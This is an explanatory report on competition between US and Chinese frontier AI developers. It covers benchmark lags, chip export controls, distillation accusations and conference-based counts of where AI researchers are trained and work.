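# Competition between US and Chinese AI developers: talent, investment and pressure on safety testing

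## Who is competing, and how close are they?

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, known as frontier models. These models write software, answer questions, operate computers and, increasingly, find and exploit security flaws. Both governments treat them as a matter of national security as well as commerce, and since 2022 the US has restricted China's access to the advanced chips used to train them.

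The rivalry could also affect safety testing. Before and during a release, developers check a model for dangerous capabilities, ways people could misuse it and unintended behaviour. This takes time, and a company that expects its rivals to hurry may hurry too. The pressure on a developer depends partly on who its rivals are and how closely they follow.

### The developers

The five leading US developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude and was founded by former OpenAI employees; Google, whose DeepMind division builds Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok. The Chinese developers are more varied. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, are large internet companies, while Xiaomi makes phones and cars. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are younger firms that work almost entirely on AI. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund,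 and Z.ai, which many people still call Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University.

US and Chinese developers differ most visibly in what they give away. Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an app or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run or modify the model and the developer cannot recall it.

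DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of most of their main models, and Tencent and Xiaomi have published many of theirs. Alibaba has both open and closed models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-235B as open and the larger Qwen3-Max as available only through an interface. ByteDance keeps its leading Doubao models closed. Among US developers, Anthropic publishes no Claude weights. OpenAI and Google keep their flagship models closed but have released smaller open ones, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4. Meta published the weights of its popular Llama models but offered Muse Spark, released in April 2026, only through an interface.

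### What a frontier model needs

An AI developer needs researchers, capital, chips and data. Researchers design the model and the training method. Capital pays for the researchers and, above all, for data centres full of specialised chips, most of them from the American company Nvidia. Developers call the computing power these provide "compute". The data consists of enormous quantities of text, code and images, plus smaller, more carefully chosen sets of worked examples.

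Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict its data and acquires its basic abilities, which takes a lot of compute and time. In post-training, the developer refines how the model handles particular tasks, often with examples of good answers.

Good training examples are expensive, and distillation is a cheap way to get them. A developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, records the answers and trains its own model on them. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but the dispute between American and Chinese firms is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

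### How far behind are the Chinese models?

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). An open-weight model's lag is how long ago closed models had the same score. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and around 7 points. The scores below come from the May 2026 data.

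| Developer | Country | Model and release date | ECI | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 159 | Closed |
| Google | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 157 | Closed |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 156 | Closed |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 155 | Closed |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 152 | Open |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Plus, March 2026 | 149 | Closed |
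| xAI | US | Grok 4, July 2025 | 147 | Closed |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5, February 2026 | 147 | Open |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 146 | Open |

These numbers are less precise than they look. Epoch's uncertainty ranges for Kimi K2.6 (148 to 159) and GPT-5.5 Pro (156 to 167) overlap. A lag in months also doesn't measure how long a follower would need to catch up, since the leaders keep improving. If they speed up, a follower can stay four months behind while the difference in ability grows.

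The open-weight lag is often quoted as China's national lag, but it includes American open models and excludes closed Chinese ones. If Alibaba or ByteDance had a closed model better than anything Moonshot or Z.ai had published, the open-weight figure would overstate China's distance from the frontier. This made little difference in the spring of 2026, because the best open models were Chinese and Kimi K2.6 outscored Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus. It is harder to rule out that the figure understates that distance, because Epoch can only score models it can access, and a leading developer that holds back a strong model for months looks weaker than it is.

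In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in cyber capabilities only. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the most advanced closed models. Through most of 2025, the institute had found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

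The range of 4 to 7 months comes from two kinds of test. In the first, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or breaking a piece of cryptography. The tasks ranged in difficulty from those for a technically minded novice to those for an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February.

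In the second kind of test, a model has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network by itself. One such attack, on a corporate network of about 20 machines, takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI gives the network tests less weight because it has few of them and because a model that stalls halfway may lack either hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are. It warns against generalizing the result to other abilities.

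Later tests of cyber skills do not show the gap continuing to close. In joint testing by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, The Decoder reported. In *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, Epoch AI estimated on 16 October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, was 6 to 7 months behind. In September, Epoch found a lag of about 7 months on a visual reasoning test using photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

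The figures support a rough gap of three to seven months, shorter on broad indices and longer on some specialised skills. They are weak evidence of a trend, because AISI and Epoch use different tests and because the closed models made an unusually large jump in cyber ability in April 2026, which any follower would need time to match. Even a six-month gap gives little protection. Epoch reported in late October that GLM-5.3 could turn public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

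### The chip controls

Washington has more control over chips than over any other input. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, introduced the main restrictions in October 2022 and tightened them in October 2023. BIS said they were meant to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips critical for military advantage. The 2023 rules also covered chips going to other countries if the customer was a company headquartered in China.

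The export rules did not expressly cover renting chips, so a Chinese developer could rent time on Nvidia chips in someone else's data center abroad. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, and The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this rise to demand from China.

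US policy on chip exports has fluctuated. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. In January 2026 it loosened the controls on direct sales to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips.

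Renting advanced chips became harder for Chinese companies in November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that will supply a "significant" volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre operator that already has the chips needs a licence to take on such a customer. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for companies based in the US.

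The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch conversion cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

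Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, its model of January 2026. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. By a rough calculation, 750 H100s running at 40 per cent of that peak would take a little over seven months to do the same job. A developer below the threshold could therefore reproduce an older model slowly, but it could hardly train a much larger one every six months. Spreading the work over several sites would not avoid the limit, because BIS counts linked data centres together.

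Operators who already serve Chinese customers at this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS decides each application on its merits, so the effect depends on how many licences it grants. The legal basis is also open to dispute, because BIS's claim that the 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice.

### Distillation and the delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

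American developers have also tried to stop Chinese developers from distilling their models, which means training new models on their outputs. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot of trying to extract its models' protected reasoning, the working that a model produces before it answers. Both companies say they now detect and disrupt such activity. Moonshot had told China's *National Business Daily* in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes in architecture, not distillation.

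Outsiders cannot easily check the charge because the accusers hold the logs, and the accusers have a commercial interest in making it. A Reuters report of 26 November, carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, offers some indirect support. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month. It was late, and a person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation. If that is right, Z.ai had been relying to some degree on outputs from American models. But the claim rests on one anonymous source, and Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters. In the same week, the company released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said that its design matched models three or four times its size.

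The November chip rule was a week old at the time of the report, so it can explain little of the delay up to then. The same source thought the rule could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot has more to lose, because it rents most of its training compute and prefers overseas providers. It has released a major model about every six months. Another unnamed source said Moonshot expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. In that case, Kimi K4 might arrive around mid-2027. Moonshot has looked for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

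Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation affect post-training and so slow the updates Chinese developers release between flagship models. Losing rented compute, he said, affects the large pretraining runs behind the flagships (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). He expects Chinese models to fall further behind the leading American ones in the near term.

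Some Chinese developers are more exposed to the controls than others. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than their competitors do, whereas Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems on its Ascend chips. He called 2027 a critical year for learning whether such systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, the controls will have delayed Chinese developers but left them less dependent on American hardware. BIS guidance of 1 December gives some existing data-centre operators until 17 February 2027 to get permission, so the full effect on Chinese releases will not be visible before then.

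### Three contests in one word

"Race" can refer to a contest between firms, between countries, or over the use of AI across an economy, and people often cite evidence about one of these in arguments about another.

A developer's closest rivals are usually in its own country. In Epoch's May data, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about 4 points of one another, while the best Chinese model was almost 8 points behind OpenAI's. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI therefore had more reason to worry about losing its lead within a month to Google or Anthropic than to Moonshot. Chinese developers are also close to one another, and they compete for the same customers and scarce chips. This matters for any claim that rivalry with China makes American companies cut their testing short, because much of the pressure would remain if China dropped out.

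The contest between countries is over which state has the stronger AI industry and what its armed forces and intelligence services can do with it. Export controls are part of this contest because they hold back every Chinese developer that relies on American chips but do not affect the rivalry among American developers. It is disputed whether China's government is racing towards human-level AI.

Deployment, the use of AI in factories, schools, offices and public services, depends less on having the best model. Jia Zijian, the founder of a Chinese education company, said in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that the chip restrictions had barely affected firms that build AI into their products, because very few train their own models. Price matters more in deployment, and Chinese developers compete strongly on it. AISI estimated that, at advertised rates,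 one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far, but many businesses do not need the strongest model available, and a country could trail at the frontier for years and still use AI more widely.

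## Where are leading AI researchers trained, and where do they work?

Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so most comparisons between the US and China count conference authors. The usual choice is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the largest and most prestigious meeting in the field, which accepted about a quarter of the more than 21,000 papers submitted in 2025. Accepted papers list their authors, so anyone can look up where those people studied and where they work.

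China overtook the US in its share of NeurIPS authors between 2022 and 2025. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026), puts 41 per cent of these authors in China and 34 per cent in the US. In 2022 the US had 46 per cent and China 27. The lead is probably real, but it is better evidence about universities than about the companies that build frontier models.

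### How to count a researcher

The method comes from MacroPolo, the in-house think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee wrote its first Global AI Talent Tracker, which covered the 2019 conference. The institute launched it with *New report assesses the global balance and flow of top AI talent* (2020). *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) covered the 2022 conference. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Ma, who had worked there, continued the series at Carnegie China.

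MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes how staff looked up each author's first degree, highest degree and current affiliation on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public pages. An author's origin is the country of their first degree, so a Chinese-origin researcher is anyone with a first degree from a university in China, whatever their nationality. A Tencent engineer in an American office counts as working in the US, and Hong Kong counts as part of China. A country's retention rate is the share of researchers with a first degree from that country who now work there.

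Looking people up by hand is slow, so MacroPolo drew small random samples of 175 papers with 675 authors for 2019 and 186 papers with 867 authors for 2022. The margin of error was 7 percentage points for the whole conference and larger for any subgroup, such as foreign graduates working in the US.

Ma and Yang used AI tools to cover far more people. NeurIPS 2025 accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors, and Ma and Yang analysed 10,280 of those authors, or 40 per cent, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). They took the career histories from OpenReview, the platform NeurIPS uses for submissions, where researchers enter their own details, according to Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026). People then checked the results.

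A sample this large has almost no random error, but it may have a bias that the older samples lacked. It includes only researchers who filled in their full history, from first degree to current employer, and they may differ from those who didn't.

### Home-trained in China, foreign-trained in the US

In the 2025 sample, 57 per cent of authors had a first degree from China and 13 per cent had one from the US. China's retention rate was 69 per cent, up from 57 per cent in 2022. The US rate was 89 per cent.

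Nearly all the authors in the sample who work in China also studied there, unlike those who work in the US. Of the full sample, 57 per cent studied in China and 69 per cent of that group now work there, so 39 per cent did both, compared with 41 per cent who work in China in total. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the workplace shares to one decimal, 40.6 per cent for China and 34.2 per cent for the US. On those figures, only about 100 of the roughly 4,200 authors working in China took their first degree elsewhere. Some may be Chinese nationals who went abroad for university and came home.

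In the sample of NeurIPS authors, 13 per cent took their first degree in the US, and 89 per cent of those work there, so about 12 per cent of the sample both studied and work in the US. Since 34 per cent of the sample works in the US, roughly two-thirds of the NeurIPS authors working there took their first degree abroad.

More of the top AI researchers at US organisations took their first degree in China than in any other country. The news site KrASIA, citing the Paulson Institute, reports that 38 per cent of them in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Chinese-origin share of researchers working in the US rose by 4 percentage points between 2022 and 2025. If Carnegie started from the same base, the share was about 42 per cent in 2025, well above the third or so who have an American first degree.

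China's share of the workforce grew because more authors had studied in China and a higher proportion of them worked there. The share of authors who had both studied and worked in China rose from about 26 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. The two changes contributed about equally, since either one alone would have raised the figure to about 32 per cent.

The number of researchers working in the US may have grown even as the American share fell. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022 and more than twice as many in 2025. If the number of authors grew at the same rate as the number of papers, the number working in the US rose by about 60 per cent, while the number working in China more than tripled.

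### The "net gain" of 2,145 researchers

The Carnegie Endowment also reports that the US "saw a net gain of +2,145 researchers in 2025", while China had a net loss of 1,729. Despite the phrase "in 2025", these figures cannot be one year's migration. About 3,500 people in the sample work in the US, so three in five of them would have had to arrive within twelve months.

The numbers fit a different calculation, which subtracts the researchers who took their first degree in a country from those employed there. The US employs 34.2 per cent of the 10,280 researchers, or 3,516, and 13 per cent, or about 1,340, have an American first degree, a difference of roughly 2,180. China employs 4,174 and educated about 5,860, a deficit of roughly 1,690. Both results are within rounding error of the published figures, and first-degree shares of 13.3 and 57.4 per cent, which round to 13 and 57, reproduce those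 figures almost exactly.

The "gain" is therefore a balance built up over whole careers, in which a student who left Beijing for California in 2005 counts as much as one who left in 2025. The US employs about two and a half times as many NeurIPS authors as started out at its own universities, while China employs about 70 per cent as many as started out at Chinese ones. These figures cannot show whether movement between the two countries is speeding up or slowing down.

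### Thirty to one

For every researcher in the sample with an American first degree who works in China, 30 with a Chinese first degree work in the US. The ratio compares two groups of people who were working abroad in the same year, whenever they had moved, but news reports have treated it as a measure of movement. The summary of The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes the one researcher as having made "the opposite journey". IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* refers to a "reverse move".

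Much of the imbalance comes from the size of the two pools. The sample has about 4.4 Chinese-origin researchers for every US-origin one (57 divided by 13), so the ratio would be 4.4 to 1 even if members of both groups were equally likely to work in the other country. The actual ratio is 30 to 1, so a NeurIPS author with a Chinese first degree is about seven times (30 divided by 4.4) as likely to work in the US as an author with an American first degree is to work in China. About a quarter of Chinese-origin authors work in the US, and 3 or 4 per cent of US-origin authors work in China.

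In 2022, the raw ratio of Chinese-origin researchers working in the US to US-origin researchers working in China was 46 to 1. The New York Times' *In One Key A.I. Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S* reports that about 18 per cent of authors that year had a first degree from the US and 46 per cent had one from China, so the adjusted ratio was about 18 to 1. The drop from 18 to 7 is large, but it rests on a handful of people. MacroPolo's 2022 sample of 867 authors would have included about 150 Chinese-origin researchers working in the US. At 46 to 1, that implies only three or four US-origin researchers in China, and two more would have brought the raw ratio to about 30 to 1.

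### A second count of the same conference

The Economist published its own analysis of NeurIPS 2025 in March 2026, six months before Ma and Yang. Its journalists applied MacroPolo's method to 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. They chose the papers at random, so their results are a useful check on a sample of people with complete online profiles.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025, Carnegie Endowment | 2025, The Economist |
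|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 46–47% | 57% | 51% |
| First degree from the US | 20% | about 18% | 13% | 12% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% | 37% |
| Working in the US | 59% | 46% | 34% | 32% |
| Chinese retention rate | about a third | 57–58% | 69% | 68% |

The figures for 2019 and 2022 come from MacroPolo's samples. The Economist's workplace shares for 2025 are for researchers at Chinese and American organisations, which is not quite the same as researchers located in each country. A researcher at an American company's laboratory in Beijing could be counted under either country.

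The two counts for 2025 have similar retention figures, and China leads in both, by 5 points in one and 7 in the other. They differ most, by 6 points, in the share of authors who started out in China. A random sample of 600 papers would have a margin of error of about 4 points, if it scales as MacroPolo's does, so Ma and Yang's sample may contain too many Chinese graduates.

In The Economist's figures, the share of authors with a Chinese first degree rose from 29 to 47 per cent between 2019 and 2022, then hardly changed. If those figures are right, most of the growth in China's workforce since 2022 came from graduates staying or returning. Higher retention is a better established cause of China's rise than the growth in Chinese-trained researchers, because it appears in both counts.

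Estimates also differ on whether American research has come to rely more on Chinese graduates. The Economist found that roughly 35 per cent of authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree, about as many as had an American one. If the 2022 figure was 38 per cent, that is a slight fall, but Ma and Yang report a rise to about 42 per cent. At least a third of NeurIPS authors in the US therefore have a Chinese first degree, but it is unclear whether the share is rising.

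The Economist also counted lead authors by where they were based, which avoids the problem of education records. It found 2,152 in China (about 37 per cent) and 1,810 in the US (31 per cent). This was the first time that more papers had a lead author in China than in either the US or Europe. The figures for all countries add up to nearly 5,800, about one for each accepted paper, so this is a nearly complete count rather than a sample.

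The Economist added that top researchers based in China could outnumber those based in the US by two to one by 2028 if the trend of the past decade continues. This projection is based on a few data points, and changes in visa rules, salaries or the conference's popularity could alter the trend.

The 2022 figures in Ma and Yang's Carnegie study mostly match earlier ones. They found that China produced 46 per cent of top researchers that year, compared with MacroPolo's 47 per cent. Their retention rate is 57 per cent, compared with 58 per cent in The Economist. Multiplying China's share of top researchers by the retention rate gives about 26 or 27 per cent, which is consistent with Ma and Yang's share for authors working in China.

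The American workplace share of 46 per cent is harder to confirm. MacroPolo reported that people of Chinese and American origin, as judged by their degrees, together made up 75 per cent of top researchers at US institutions. Those of Chinese origin made up 38 per cent, which leaves 37 per cent of American origin. Only about 18 per cent of the whole sample was of American origin, so even if they all worked in the US, US institutions employed at most about 49 per cent of the sample. A share of 46 per cent is consistent with that limit, but so is one several points lower. If the true share was lower, the American decline since 2022 has been less steep than the 46 per cent figure implies.

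### Counts of the wider workforce

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of data on the field, seems to contradict this by describing the US as "still home to more AI talent than any other country", but its comparison leaves out China. The data come from Zeki, a company that tracks AI researchers and inventors outside China, as the Indian news site ThePrint explains. Zeki counted 220,520 in the US, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* also notes that Zeki's data cover 115 countries but not China.

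Counts of people who publish on AI put China far ahead of the US. The data company Digital Science finds 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the US, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (Zhang, 2025) cites a separate report that put China's total at 52,000 in 2024, up from fewer than 10,000 in 2015. The largest employers in that report were Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which had 3,453 researchers. Tencent had 992 and Alibaba 633.

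Zeki's figure for the US is almost sixteen times Digital Science's. Both could be correct, because Zeki's includes inventors and draws on a far wider range of people. But a count of a country's AI researchers means little without its definition, and totals from different companies cannot be compared directly.

A lead in researchers does not automatically bring a lead in models. According to Stanford HAI, China leads in the number of AI publications, citations and patents granted, and produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. Yet American organisations produced about five notable models in 2025 for every three from China. More chips and money could explain the American lead in models, as could a mismatch between the people who write conference papers and the people who build the models.

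### Students, degrees and silent companies

Many NeurIPS authors are students, and a doctoral student who helped with one paper counts as much as the head of a laboratory. In Digital Science's data, which The Economist also used, 47 per cent of China's AI researchers are students, against about 30 per cent in the West. If the same proportions held in Ma and Yang's sample, researchers who had finished their studies and worked in China would make up about 22 per cent of it, and those in the US about 24 per cent, so China's lead would disappear. The real proportions at NeurIPS may be different, but the comparison is clearly sensitive to them. A young workforce is also an advantage, because today's students will be the experienced researchers of the 2030s.

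The standard for counting as a "top" researcher has also changed, because NeurIPS accepted four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. For the 2022 edition, MacroPolo also studied the 955 people who wrote the 190 papers chosen for oral presentation, roughly the top 2 per cent of submissions. It traced all of them, so there was no sampling error. Far more of them worked in the US than in any other country. China's lead in 2025 is among everyone with an accepted paper, and the US could still lead among the most select researchers.

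A first degree is a rough guide to where researchers come from and a poor guide to where they learned to do research. Kaiming He studied at Tsinghua, took his doctorate in Hong Kong and helped to invent the residual network, a design that underlies most modern AI models, at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. He counts as "Chinese-origin" and now works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Google DeepMind. Fei-Fei Li grew up in Sichuan but counts as American because she took her first degree at Princeton. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's chief executive, has a first degree from Tsinghua and a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon. In these studies he would count as a researcher whom China retained, although an American university trained him for research.

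American universities contribute most to the shared pool of researchers through graduate training. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report*, from January 2025, found that people without US citizenship earned 59 per cent of the AI-relevant doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022. It also found that China awards more AI-relevant doctorates and bachelor's degrees than the US, and that its numbers are growing faster. But the council wrote that the US "still produces a larger share of top AI researchers", which is hard to reconcile with MacroPolo's figures for first degrees unless "produces" refers to later training.

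The most serious gap is in data on the frontier developers. Studies of this kind miss researchers who never submit a paper, and the leading American companies have become more secretive. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or length of training for several of their largest models. The Economist warned that such secrecy might make its own sample unrepresentative. It added that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and that China's habit of publishing its models may carry over to publishing research.

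Peking University topped the Carnegie Endowment's ranking of institutions for 2025, a position Google held in the 2022 edition. The change may be because Chinese universities have grown stronger, Google has published less, or both.

Counting researchers who do not publish could erase China's lead. That lead, 6.4 percentage points among 25,677 authors, comes to about 1,600 people. The two countries would be level if American companies employed about 1,600 more non-publishing researchers of the same standard than Chinese companies do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI together could plausibly account for much of that difference, though nobody outside the companies can check.

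The limited evidence on AI developers' staff is consistent with the conference data on training. The Economist examined 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15 per cent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, even though the list included marketing, design and leadership staff. According to a leaked list, half of the first researchers at Meta's "superintelligence lab" came from China. By contrast, none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1, the model that startled American rivals in January 2025, had a degree from outside China.

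## Who moves between the two countries, and why?

News reports often describe a "reverse brain drain" of AI researchers from the US to China, but they use the phrase for three very different groups: researchers who have only ever studied and worked in China, graduates who go home after a degree abroad, and senior staff who leave American companies for Chinese ones. Most of China's gain comes from the first group. Few established Chinese researchers have left the US, but the number seems to be rising, and some of those who left now run major AI projects in China.

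### Researchers who never left China

In the most detailed study of a single company's staff, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. They used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research that records the institutions authors list on their publications. Of the 201 people with a known institution, 111 (55 per cent) had listed only Chinese ones. Another 49 had listed an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year.

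The Hoover Institution, the Stanford University think tank that published the study, updated it in June 2026. By then DeepSeek had released two more papers, and the pool had grown to 356 authors. Of the 271 with known institutions, 145 (53.5 per cent) had spent their whole recorded careers in China, and 80 had some American affiliation. Not all of these authors are researchers. The paper on DeepSeek's V3 model lists 197 authors, including 30 who labelled data and 17 who worked in business and compliance.

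The true share who never left China is probably higher. OpenAlex has to infer who wrote each paper, and many Chinese names are spelled the same in Latin letters. The American institutions it linked to DeepSeek's authors include Boston Children's Hospital, a fuel-cell maker and ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers. Some of these links surely belong to namesakes. Such mix-ups would also add the namesakes' citations to the authors' records, which may partly explain why the authors with American experience appear to be the most cited.

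Zegart and Johnston also conclude that the US fails to keep the people it trains. In the update, 70 per cent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. But the sample includes only people who had worked on a DeepSeek paper, which leaves out nearly all the Chinese researchers who went to America and stayed. A study of Chinese staff at Google would have the opposite bias. The DeepSeek data are good evidence that a Chinese company can build a strong model with mostly home-trained staff, but they cannot measure how many people the US loses.

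Fewer students may also be trying to leave China. A Tsinghua University official told the Financial Times that about 20 per cent of its engineering graduates now apply for American doctorates, down from 50 per cent before the pandemic, according to VietNamNet's *Lý do các nhà khoa học AI hàng đầu ồ ạt rời*. This is one official's estimate, but Tsinghua matters more than most universities because its graduates made up 4 per cent of all authors at NeurIPS in 2025.

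### Graduates who come home

A growing share of Chinese researchers who study abroad return to China. The Economist found that 12 per cent of Chinese NeurIPS authors with a graduate degree from another country had returned in 2019 and 28 per cent in 2025, as reprinted in La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*. The 2019 figure is based on few people. MacroPolo's sample that year had about 195 authors with a Chinese first degree, so even if all of them had studied abroad, 12 per cent would be only 23 people. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain a rise this large.

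Returnees remain a small part of China's AI workforce. In The Economist's 2025 data, 68 per cent of authors with a Chinese first degree worked in China and 32 per cent worked elsewhere. If 72 per cent of those with a foreign graduate degree were still abroad, the foreign-trained made up at most about 44 per cent of all authors with a Chinese first degree (32 divided by 0.72). The 28 per cent of the foreign-trained who had returned were then at most 12 per cent of the total, so at least four in five of those working in China had no foreign graduate degree. Returnees can therefore explain at most 12 of the 31 points by which China's retention rate rose between 2019 and 2025.

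Four in five of the roughly 6,700 Chinese nationals who received research doctorates in the US between July 2023 and June 2024 intended to stay, according to an official American census reported by Mint in May 2026. The share who actually stay has fallen slowly. In the early 2000s, more than nine in ten Chinese nationals with an American science or engineering doctorate were still in the country five years after graduating. The rate had fallen to about 83 per cent by 2023, according to Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*.

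Other figures suggest a faster change. Mint also cites a LinkedIn survey of more than 1,000 Chinese doctoral students overseas, in which 59 per cent planned to return in 2025, up from 38 per cent a year earlier. The survey was not limited to students in the US, and plans often change once job offers arrive. China's Education Ministry counted 535,600 students returning in 2025, compared with 415,600 in 2023, but that total covers all subjects and levels of study.

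### Senior staff who leave American companies

The best-known returnees held important jobs in American laboratories. Wu Yonghui, a vice-president of research at Google who helped develop Gemini, left to lead ByteDance's AI research. Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent, which made him chief AI scientist. Zhou Hao, who had led work on reinforcement learning for Gemini, joined Alibaba in January 2026, according to The Business Times' *归国者* ("The Returnees"). Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, now accounts for much of the progress in reasoning and coding.

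Not every such departure leads to China. Another researcher named Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google in 2025, partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat, according to The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

Nobody has a full count of senior departures. VietNamNet reported that three recruitment firms in China and San Francisco told the Financial Times in April 2026 that they had helped more than 30 researchers move from the US to China in the previous 12 months, up from only a handful the year before. Their count excludes anyone who moved without their help, and the firms have a commercial interest in describing a boom.

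Movement within China is much easier to find. Nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed team, which builds its main models, in about a year, and roughly 30 of them went to Tencent, according to *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Tencent thus took about as many people from that one team as three recruiters brought home from the whole of the US.

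### Eighty-seven out of a hundred

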